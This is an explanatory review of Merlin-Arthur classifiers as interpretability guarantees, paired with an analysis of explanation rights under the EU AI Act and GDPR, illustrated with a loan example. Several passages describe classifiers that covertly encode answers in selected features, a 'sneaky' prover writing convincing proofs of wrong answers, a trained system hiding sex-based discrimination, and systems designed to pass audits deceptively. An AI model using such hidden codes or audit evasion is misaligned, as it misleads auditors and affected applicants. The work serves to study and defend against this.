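*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, so neither indicates whether a picture shows a boat or an island. Suppose the selector sends a patch of sea whenever the picture shows a boat, and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. The deciding program can learn this code and classify every picture correctly. Anyone who reads the explanations will wrongly think that sea distinguishes boats from islands.

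The same could happen in the loan example. The selector could send the late-payment entry for everyone the rule refuses and the loan-size entry for everyone it accepts. The deciding program would refuse whenever it received a late-payment entry, whatever the entry said. The two programs together would reproduce the rule perfectly, and the bank would tell every refused applicant that the decision rested on her late-payment record.

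Programs trained together can develop such codes without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick out about 10% of each beer review regardless of relevance, then trained a predictor to judge from these fragments whether the reviewer liked the aroma. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the aroma. In another example, the selector selected a full stop as evidence that a review was positive.

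### Adding an adversary

Wäldchen and colleagues add a third program to prevent this. They name two of the three programs after the characters in the Merlin-Arthur protocol, an interactive proof in which a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin, tries to convince a checker, Arthur.

- Merlin selects features that help Arthur reach the correct class.
- Morgana selects features from the same record to lead Arthur to the wrong class.
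- Arthur receives the features without knowing who sent them, and answers with a class or "don't know".

Morgana can exploit the code by sending sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". During training, Arthur therefore learns to answer "don't know" when it receives only sea or sky. Merlin then has to send part of the boat, and Morgana cannot find a boat in a picture of an island.

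The training balances two errors. Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) · (error on Merlin's features) + γ · (error on Morgana's features)

where γ sets how much weight to give to resisting Morgana.

In the loan example, suppose Merlin may send two features and their values. For the first applicant, Merlin sends {H, U}, a short history and heavy card use. This certificate is also the applicant's sufficient reason. The rule accepts nobody who has both features, so Morgana cannot produce the same certificate from the record of any accepted applicant. To show that someone should be accepted, Merlin can send one favourable value from each part of the rule, such as light card use and a small loan. Arthur then decides all sixteen combinations correctly, and Morgana never succeeds.

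The result depends on how many features Merlin may send. If he may send only one, Arthur would have to answer "don't know" every time to ensure that Morgana could never mislead him, because every single value occurs in both refused and accepted combinations. A short history, for example, occurs in five of the refused combinations and three of the accepted ones. With three features, Merlin could send {H, U, D}. Morgana cannot produce this from an accepted record either, so the explanation would again include the irrelevant late payment and still pass every test. A Merlin-Arthur certificate can therefore contain a redundant feature, which a sufficient reason cannot.

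### What the theorems guarantee

Let c(x) be the correct class of record x, and let A, M and M̂ stand for Arthur, Merlin and Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues define two scores, each taken for whichever class has the worse result:

- Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class when it receives Merlin's features: P[A(M(x)) = c(x)].
- Soundness is the probability that Arthur avoids the wrong class when it receives Morgana's features. "Don't know" counts as a success here, but as a failure for completeness.

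Anyone who can run the programs on test data can estimate both scores. The quantity of real interest is precision. The precision of a certificate is the share of people with those feature values who belong to the same class as the person it came from. Its average over the population is

Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x( c(x) = c(y), given that x contains M(y) ) ]

A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, while {H, U} has a precision of 1. Precision is hard to measure directly on complex data because a piece of an image large enough to indicate the class rarely appears twice in a dataset.

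The first theorem links precision to the game between the three programs. It holds Merlin's strategy fixed and assumes that Arthur and Morgana play as well as possible against each other. If ε is the share of records on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur or Morgana misleads Arthur, then Merlin's features determine the class with certainty in some part of the population that covers at least 1 − ε of it.

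The proof removes every record on which Arthur fails. If a remaining record contained a certificate that Merlin uses for the opposite class, Morgana could have sent Arthur that certificate and misled him, so the record would already have been removed.

The theorem assumes two classes, exactly one correct class for each record, and a perfect Morgana. A perfect Morgana has to try every permitted set of features, which is feasible for small records. A census record with 14 entries, for instance, contains 3,432 sets of seven entries.

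A second theorem allows all three programs to be imperfect and covers the whole population. If completeness is at least 1 − ε_c and soundness at least 1 − ε_s, then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B)

Here B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on records that contain a certificate Merlin could use. The asymmetric feature correlation κ is a property of the data.

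Precision in turn sets a minimum on how much information a certificate contains. When the two classes are equally common, the class carries one bit of information, and a certificate supplies on average at least 1 − H_b(Pr(M)) bits, where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table applies both formulas. The 0.28 bits in the first row is an example from *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025).

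| Completeness and soundness | κ/α | Precision is at least | Information guaranteed (of 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 90% each | 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99% each | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 99% each | 6 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 99% each | 100 | 0.49 | 0 |

In the best case, two scores of 90% guarantee little more than a quarter of the information, and they guarantee nothing if κ/α is large.

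### Fruit, fish and asymmetric feature correlation

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with an invented dataset of fourteen pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish.

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur accepts these as evidence. This works for twelve of the fourteen pictures. It fails for the two crowded ones, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%. But each fish appears once in each class, alone in one and in the crowd in the other, so the certificates have a precision of 0.5.

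The trick works because the fish are spread over many pictures in one class and are all in a single picture in the other. A picture with fish has a 1/6 chance of containing a particular fish in the first class and a chance of 1 in the second. The ratio, 6, is κ for this dataset. With more fish and fruit, completeness and soundness could get arbitrarily close to 100% while the certificates stayed uninformative.

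Nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small κ. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of possible certificates in one record, but this limit is often too high to be useful. For example, a credit record with 20 features contains 4,845 possible four-feature certificates. If κ were that large, guaranteeing a precision of 0.95 would require that Morgana could mislead Arthur on at most about one record in 100,000, even with perfect completeness.

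Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, asks how hard it would be for a dishonest Merlin and Arthur to exploit a large κ. Suppose Merlin can choose between an honest certificate and an uninformative one that also fits two people in the opposite class. Each uninformative certificate he uses could mislead Arthur about those two people. To keep soundness high, Merlin must therefore use as many of these certificates as possible while keeping the number of people Arthur can be misled about as small as possible. If the people are points and each uninformative certificate is a line between two of them, Merlin is looking for a small group of points with the most lines inside it, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

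Even approximating the most deceptive choice is hard. If a standard conjecture about dense groups in networks holds, no fast method can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of that choice, where m is the number of possible certificates. For 100 million certificates, that factor is about 10.

Wäldchen warns that this does not rule out deception. The most deceptive choice can be worse than the measured scores suggest by a factor on the order of m, so a much less deceptive choice could still do harm. The result also concerns the worst case, and machine learning solves many real instances of classification even though classification is NP-hard in the worst case. Wäldchen still thinks deception will probably be difficult, because a dishonest strategy must also work on new records, not just the training data.

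### The original experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a company could use the system to discriminate in secret. They trained the programs on public census records to accept only men. Merlin could send only one feature, and the researchers penalised it for sending the person's sex.

Without Morgana's influence on the training, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending education for men and working hours for women, which let Arthur infer a person's sex from the feature sent. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped this and ended the discrimination, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about what guessing would achieve.

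The same kind of manipulation succeeded against six attribution methods. Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks that used sex to reach over 98% accuracy, but none of the methods strongly highlighted sex.

But they had removed marital status and relationship from the census data because both correlate strongly with sex. When they put these back and kept the heavier penalty, Merlin mostly sent the relationship feature, and Arthur identified sex with 71% accuracy. The theory allows this because an entry such as "husband" is informative about sex. Someone still has to decide whether using such an entry amounts to discrimination.

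A second set of experiments used handwritten digits, such as 2s and 4s. These images are simple enough for the same fragment to recur, so the researchers could estimate precision directly. One fragment of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The theoretical bound, calculated assuming modest values of κ and α, was always below the measured precision. The bound was close to that precision when Merlin could send many pixels, but much lower when Merlin could send only a few.

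These tests are small. Each run took less than 15 minutes, and in the census experiment a single feature determined the answer. The tests support the theory but do not show that it works for a commercial system.

### From pixels to concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) applies the method to harder images. A separate, already trained network first translates each image into concepts. For photographs, it scores the image against 10,000 words and phrases taken from captions. Merlin and Morgana then choose 32 of these concepts instead of pixels.

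The table gives average percentages. The ordinary networks show no evidence, so they have only an accuracy, which corresponds to completeness.

| Images | Ordinary network | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 81.5 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0 | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
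| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 65.8 | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-drawn shapes) | 97.9 | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

The pixel results on CIFAR-100 show that soundness means little by itself, because Arthur can resist Morgana by answering "don't know" to almost everything. An auditor therefore needs to measure both completeness and soundness. The comparison also somewhat favors the concept version, because on CIFAR-100 the pixel version could send only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

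Turan and colleagues state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they do not calculate the guaranteed precision for any of their datasets. Their soundness scores measure resistance to the Morgana they trained, and a stronger one might fool the verifier more often. The certificates are also relative to the concepts that the first network detects. If it wrongly detects a "mug", Merlin can send "mug" as evidence and nothing in the game will expose the mistake. A lender would have less trouble with such errors, because entries such as income and card use are already readable.

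The adversary also cannot remove a misleading pattern from the training data. When the computer-drawn training set contained shortcuts, such as grey cubes linked to one class, the concept version scored 94.2% on three-class test images without them, and an ordinary network using the same concepts scored 95.0%. Once 1% of the training images came from a version without the shortcuts, the concept version scored 97.1% and the ordinary network 94.8%.

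### Prover-verifier games for language models

Merlin-Arthur classifiers are a type of prover-verifier game, a framework Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. In these games, one program learns to produce evidence and another learns to judge it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers have mainly used them in training, to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check.

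In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one program solves a problem and a second turns the solution into a proof that a verifier can check. A "sneaky" version of the second program writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. The paper proves that the programs are in equilibrium exactly when the honest version translates the original solution faithfully and the verifier is complete and sound. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, but the bound of Wäldchen and colleagues holds without one because it applies to whatever scores the programs achieve.

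Deiseroth and colleagues train language models of up to four billion parameters to answer questions from supplied documents. Merlin hides parts of a document to help the model, and Morgana hides parts to mislead it. On misleading documents, the training reduced the rate of wrong answers by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the untrained models. A lender could use such training to make a model rely on the applicant's file, but the training only lowers the error rate and doesn't prove anything about a single answer.

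### Requiring companies to use the protocol

Wäldchen suggests that regulators could require commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring, to work in this way. An audit would proceed as follows:

1. The employer makes its decisions with a Merlin-Arthur classifier.
2. The auditor treats those past decisions as the correct answers, so completeness is perfect by definition.
3. The auditor runs its own Morgana, which tries to make Arthur reach the opposite decision using applicants' real features.
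4. If Morgana rarely succeeds, the auditor concludes that Merlin's certificates are the basis of the decisions, and inspects them for race, sex or anything closely correlated with them.

Treating past decisions as correct has another advantage. The theorems require each record to have exactly one correct class. Past decisions meet this requirement if the system always treats identical records alike, but repayment does not, since two people with identical records may behave differently. The audit then examines how the system decides, without establishing whether its decisions are good.

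The proposal suits an auditor looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions better than it suits one refused applicant, because its soundness guarantee is an average over many decisions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover strategy from those that bound the average error over a set of tasks. A zero-knowledge proof is sound for each statement, whereas a Merlin-Arthur classifier with 99% soundness may fail on particular people.

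Suppose Merlin sends {U, D}, heavy card use and a late payment, for the first loan applicant, and Arthur refuses her. The rule accepts applicants with both features only if they also have a long history and a small loan. Because of that exception, a logical proof that {U, D} is sufficient for refusal would fail. But if only one accepted applicant in 200 fits the exception, Morgana can mislead Arthur about only 0.5% of accepted applicants, and the bank passes its audit with 99.5% soundness. The applicant then proves that the late payment was a mistake. Merlin sends {H, U} instead, and Arthur refuses her again.

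Wäldchen and colleagues derive a bound on the precision of individual certificates from the average. If average precision is 0.98, at least 80% of people receive a certificate with precision of at least 0.9. The rest have no such assurance, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in. Sampling adds further uncertainty. By their formula, an auditor with 1,000 test records can estimate the scores only to within 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Narrowing this to one point takes about 22,000 records. The records must also be representative of the people the system will assess.

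The auditor's Morgana may also be weaker than the company's Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which Merlin shows a few numbers that add up to a particular total. Records of the opposite class contain the same numbers hidden among many others, so the certificate is uninformative. To reveal this, Morgana would have to find the numbers that add up to that total, which is an NP-hard problem. A company that designed its system around such a problem could pass an audit even if the auditor were honest and competent.

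This objection is weaker for credit decisions. With 20 features and certificates of four, the auditor can try all 4,845 sets for each applicant, or about 48 million runs of Arthur for 10,000 applicants. That is manageable if Arthur is a small network, and no Morgana can be stronger than this exhaustive search. An auditor with enough records could also skip the game, group exact figures into ranges so that the same values recur, and count how many accepted applicants match each refusal certificate.

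The proposal's biggest drawback is that the company must replace its decision system. The guarantee does not extend to a model the lender already uses, and training a Merlin-Arthur classifier to imitate that model would explain only the imitation. The new system may be less accurate, as the ImageNet results show, and somebody has to decide the cases in which Arthur answers "don't know". A lender willing to replace its system could instead adopt a short set of readable rules, which needs no adversary. Such rules are a poor substitute when the evidence consists of images or free text, so a mandate would be more useful there. However, κ is also hardest to limit in those cases, and a perfect Morgana is unattainable.

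## European Union law: the AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act and the GDPR, the European Union's main laws on automated decisions, do not require organisations to build their systems in this way. They set out what the recipient of an explanation must be able to understand or do with it, and leave the choice of method to the organisation.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

Suppose a software company uses machine learning to derive the loan rule and sells the system to the bank. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system is high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses, along with sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits. (If the bank's staff had written the rule by hand, the Act would probably not apply, since a system that only executes rules written by people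 falls outside its definition of an AI system. The GDPR would still apply.)

The provider's duties are in the following articles:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must write before the system goes on the market. It covers matters such as the system's general logic and main design choices. Its readers are the authorities and the notified bodies, which are independent organisations that certify some systems.
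- Article 13 requires a design transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output, together with instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. The bank's staff must be able to interpret an output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it.

The applicant receives nothing under these articles. Her own right is in Article 86, and it is a right against the bank. It depends on several conditions:

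- The bank made its decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.
- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The bank must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU or national law can make exceptions. The right to an explanation also does not apply where another EU law already provides it.

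The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to information about the logic of those decisions. If a loan officer reads the model's output, weighs it against other documents and then refuses the loan, the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act still covers it, because that article only requires the decision to rest on the output.

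Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it less obvious who made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. An applicant who was refused a loan had asked the German agency SCHUFA how it calculated the score. The agency outlined its method, withheld the weights, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank often could not give one because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

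The ruling reduces the number of cases in which people need Article 86. If a bank's employees routinely follow the score, the GDPR may apply even though a person signed the refusal. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 may therefore matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

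The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the AI Act duties described above in July 2026. Older guides give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all of them.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
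| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Deployer's staff | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller | Person affected | 25 May 2018 |

The 2027 date applies to Annex III systems. Providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

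The amending regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since that date, though a bank could dispute this on two grounds.

One objection to relying on Article 86 before December 2027 is that it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, does not apply until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and does not depend on that provision.

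The other ground is harder to answer. If a high-risk system was already in service before the postponed date, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts the bank from Article 86 for any model it uses today, even after December 2027, until the model's design changes significantly. Private lenders have no deadline like the one of 2 August 2030 for public bodies. The regulation's preamble extends the exemption to later copies, so a provider that lawfully sells one bank a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks under the exemption.

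An applicant could argue that this exemption was not meant to cover explanations. According to the preamble, its purpose is to give providers enough time, which they need to redesign and certify a product. A bank that already has the system's instructions needs much less time to explain a decision in a letter. But the wording of the article favours the bank, and the amending regulation does not mention Article 86. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it doesn't, a lender could retrain its model every month and remain exempt.

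Even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know that they can use it. The deployer's duty to tell them that a high-risk system was involved is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it starts only in December 2027. For now, the GDPR gives an applicant who wants an explanation a much firmer basis for requesting one.

### The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The customer who was refused a 10-euro mobile phone contract had already won in Austria before her case reached the EU's court. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its assessment, and the agency challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The ruling became final, and the customer asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the agency had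 explained enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling.

She took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what to order. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
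- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also proposed that the agency hand over a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

In the loan example, such a list could show that the bank had not applied its published rule. That rule and the bank's harsher secret rule give different results for three of the sixteen combinations. In all three, the person has a late payment and a small loan, and does not have both a short history and heavy card use. One refused applicant on the list with any of these combinations would be enough to prove that the bank had not followed the published rule. But the list consists of other people's data, and those people have rights too.

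On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let her use her rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. She cannot contest it effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so the controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

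The Court held that a controller cannot answer merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must give an explanation even if its model is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court suggested that it might be clear enough, for example, to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

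It dealt separately with the contradiction between the very good score and the refusal. If the agency failed to give the customer the profile it had prepared for the mobile operator, she can obtain that profile through her right of access to her own data. If the profile differed from the result the agency had told her about, the agency must explain how it arrived at the actual profile.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check whether it is true. The judgment requires less disclosure than the expert would have. The controller must give a true account of the procedure it actually applied, and the judgment confirms that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15. But the controller does not have to give her the means to test the account herself. She would need a formula and a set of values to recompute her score.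 These are hard to read, but the Court did not forbid a controller to add them to a readable explanation.

The identity guarantees would help most here. The law now requires the explanation to describe the rule the lender actually applied, and a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof is evidence that it does.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR precludes such a blanket rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with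 no information.

A scoring rule can easily qualify as a trade secret under EU law, which protects information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Before the judgment, an Austrian company whose rule met this definition could expect to keep it from the applicant, but now the company at least has to show the rule to someone independent.

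This procedure reveals more about the rule than a zero-knowledge proof does. A judge who can read the rule can check whether it uses race or sex or contains an obvious error, whereas someone who checks a zero-knowledge proof learns only that the proved statement is true. However, the judge relies on the company to hand over the rule it actually used. A bank that had refused people under the harsher rule could give her the published one, and she could not detect the switch by reading it.

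A dated commitment would close this gap, because the judge could check the file against it. A proof tied to the same commitment would show that this rule produced the refusal. With both, she would not need the expert's list of other people's scores.

Lenders might also try to use guarantees to disclose less. According to the judgment, courts should, where possible, choose ways of communicating data that do not infringe the rights of others. A bank could argue that giving a proved sufficient reason does this, because it explains the refusal and reveals only a small part of the rule. The applicant could reply that she is entitled to the principles applied, and that one reason is only part of them. Her reply is stronger if she suspects discrimination. {H, U} is a true and complete ground for refusing her, but it doesn't show whether the bank's rule treats sex as a ground for refusing other people.

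### Official guidance and standards

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied partly on guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to state the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but they need not give a complex explanation of the algorithm or disclose it in full. The guidelines call for "real, tangible examples" only when controllers explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing, which is a separate item. This advice does not specify whether a bank should use SHAP, a counterfactual or a proved reason, although a bank would have difficulty presenting a bare table of SHAP values as a simple statement of criteria.

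There is less guidance under the AI Act. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, and the European Union cites the delay as one reason for postponing the duties for those systems. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the provider's duties on documentation, transparency and oversight. These guidelines do not have to cover Article 86, so deployers have no promise of official advice on the only explanation the Act entitles affected people to receive. Until they get some, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is probably the best guide to what "clear and meaningful" requires, since the GDPR right in that case and the Article 86 right both exist largely so that people can contest decisions.

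### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which existing explanation methods best fit the Act. They selected ten methods, each cited by at least ten of 30 surveys of the field, which together covered more than 100 methods. All ten work on any model without access to its internals.

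A legal expert among the researchers then translated each article into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, the explanation must concern one decision already made. It must include the features that influenced the output and leave out those that did not. It should stay stable when the input changes slightly, resist manipulation to some extent, and name few features. The researchers do not read Article 86 as requiring a complete account of the model's reasoning.

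The researchers gave each method a mark from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT-4o proposed the first marks, and the researchers revised every one of them after reading the literature. For each group of properties, they calculated a weighted average

w = Σ λ · s / Σ λ

where s is the mark divided by 5, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The method's overall score is the plain average of its groups.

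For example, Anchors, which searches for nearly sufficient sets of features by sampling, received 1 for stability, which is mandatory, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which is partial. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33. The table gives results for Article 86. RuleSHAP approximates a model with if-then rules guided by SHAP values, and CEM looks for minimal sets of features that support or would change a decision. The complete rows for CEM, DiCE and LIME come from applying the formula to the published marks.

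| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). For Article 11, the researchers excluded LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE because these methods explain single decisions, but the technical documentation has to describe the whole system.

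Sovrano and colleagues warn that the marks are meaningful only relative to the other nine methods, and that a high score does not prove compliance. They changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction and found that the leading methods kept their ranks. The ranking is more sensitive to the marks, which they did not vary. SHAP received 5 out of 5 for naming only features that influence the output, and another 5 for missing none of them. But in the loan example, SHAP attributes part of the refusal to a late payment that did not affect it. If this lowered both marks to 3, SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

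None of the ten methods uses cryptography, an interactive protocol or logical proofs of sufficient reasons. This follows from how the researchers chose the methods. Logical proofs need access to the model's internals, and few general surveys cite the newer techniques. The researchers also left out models that people can read directly, except those used to approximate another model.

Anchors is the method most similar to a proved sufficient reason, but its guarantee is only statistical. It lost most of its points on stability, because its search is random and can return a different rule each time. A program that deletes features in a fixed order returns the same reason whenever it explains the same decision. The winner depends on this one disputable mark, because Anchors would score 0.81 overall and overtake SHAP for first place if it received 4 for stability instead of 1. A proved reason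 might not deserve a 4, though, since stability here also means that similar people get similar explanations, which a fixed order does not ensure.

The ranking also fits poorly with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court's example of a clear explanation was telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. DiCE gives this information directly, but a SHAP value only measures a feature's contribution relative to an average.

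### Comparing the guarantees with the duties

The guarantees fit some of the duties much better than others.

| Guarantee | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) and AI Act Article 86 | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | AI Act Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Explains the result, but may omit data that the model used | Shows staff which entries to check before they uphold a refusal | Too narrow, as it concerns one decision |
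| Contrastive reason | Close to the Court's example of how different data would change the result | Shows staff which errors could reverse the decision | Too narrow, as it concerns one decision |
| Certified recourse | Goes beyond what either law requires | Warns staff about people whom no feasible change would help | Useful if it covers everyone in a described group |
| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof | Evidence of which rule the lender applied, but not an explanation | Lets a provider prove statements to the bank without revealing the model | Shows which version the documents describe |
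| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Gives readable evidence that is reliable only on average | Refers "don't know" cases to a person | Supplies test results for the whole system |

A sufficient reason alone does not meet the GDPR standard, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The model used all four of the applicant's features, but {H, U} includes only two. The bank could add that it also considered her late payment and the size of the loan, and that neither affected the decision.

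For the second loan applicant, who fails both parts of the rule, the bank should report both {H, U} and {D, L}. Each was enough for refusal by itself, so a letter that left one out would probably not contain the "main elements of the decision" that Article 86 requires. On the reading of Sovrano and colleagues, who do not treat completeness as a requirement, reporting only one might satisfy the article.

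Contrastive reasons serve the purpose of both laws better than recourse does. Suppose a lender's model would have accepted a woman had she been a man. A program that searches for recourse excludes this change because she cannot make it, but it may be the most useful fact she could learn for contesting the decision. The Court's example referred to variation in the data generally, not only to changes the person can make. Neither law gives applicants a right to advice on how to qualify next time, although a counterfactual may help them do that as well as contest the decision.

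Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help, but formal guarantees cover these decisions least, because a proof about the model does not cover the person's judgment. Suppose the loan officer reads the model's output along with a letter from the applicant's employer. The bank can prove that the model recommends refusal for everyone with a short history and heavy card use, but not that the officer would refuse all of them. Article 86 requires the bank to explain both the system's role and the decision's main elements, so the officer must explain in her own words how the employer's letter affected her decision.

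The bank may also be unable to produce a logical proof, because it needs the model's internals for that and a provider may sell only the use of the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", so a provider can sell a system that cannot explain its output, provided that the bank can interpret the output in some other way. A bank that wants to send its customers proved reasons therefore has to make them a condition of buying the system. A provider unwilling to reveal its model could compute the reason for each applicant itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which the bank could check and pass on.

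The GDPR requires a lender to explain the procedure it applied to reach its decision. A cryptographic proof that the lender computed a LIME explanation correctly concerns how it generated the explanation, not how it reached the decision. Such a proof helps only by also showing that the committed model produced this applicant's refusal.

The rights in both laws belong to each person, so a Merlin-Arthur classifier's good average performance does not make up for an uninformative certificate in one applicant's case. The program that selects the features also reads her whole record before choosing them, so the certificate alone does not show which of her data the system used.

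Proofs about a whole model belong in the Article 11 documentation, for example a proof that changing an applicant's sex never changes the outcome, or that every feature can push the decision in only one direction. Annex IV, which lists the required contents, does not call for proofs, but the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, and a proof could support that claim. People outside the certification process could also see the proof, because the amended Article 77 lets a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If many women complained about one lender, the equality authority could start by checking whether the documentation contains a proof about applicants' sex and whether the proof covers the version of the model in use.

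### Proofs that the applicant cannot read

A zero-knowledge proof is a file of numbers, and sending it alone would fail both legal tests for the same reason that sending a complex formula does. The applicant could run a program to confirm that the proof is valid, but she would learn nothing about why the bank refused her.

The bank can avoid this problem by writing the explanation in words and supplying the proof as evidence. For the first loan applicant, the letter might read: "We refused your application because your credit history is shorter than two years and you use more than 80% of your card limit. We refuse every applicant for whom both are true. We also considered your late payment and the size of the loan, but they did not affect this decision." She can understand this without knowing any cryptography. If she doubts it, she or an adviser can run the checking program.

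The proof file could be challenged under the GDPR because all the information that a controller provides under Article 15 must be in plain language, and the file is not. But the file is better seen as evidence that the information is true than as part of the information. A bank could also leave the file out of the letter and provide it on request.

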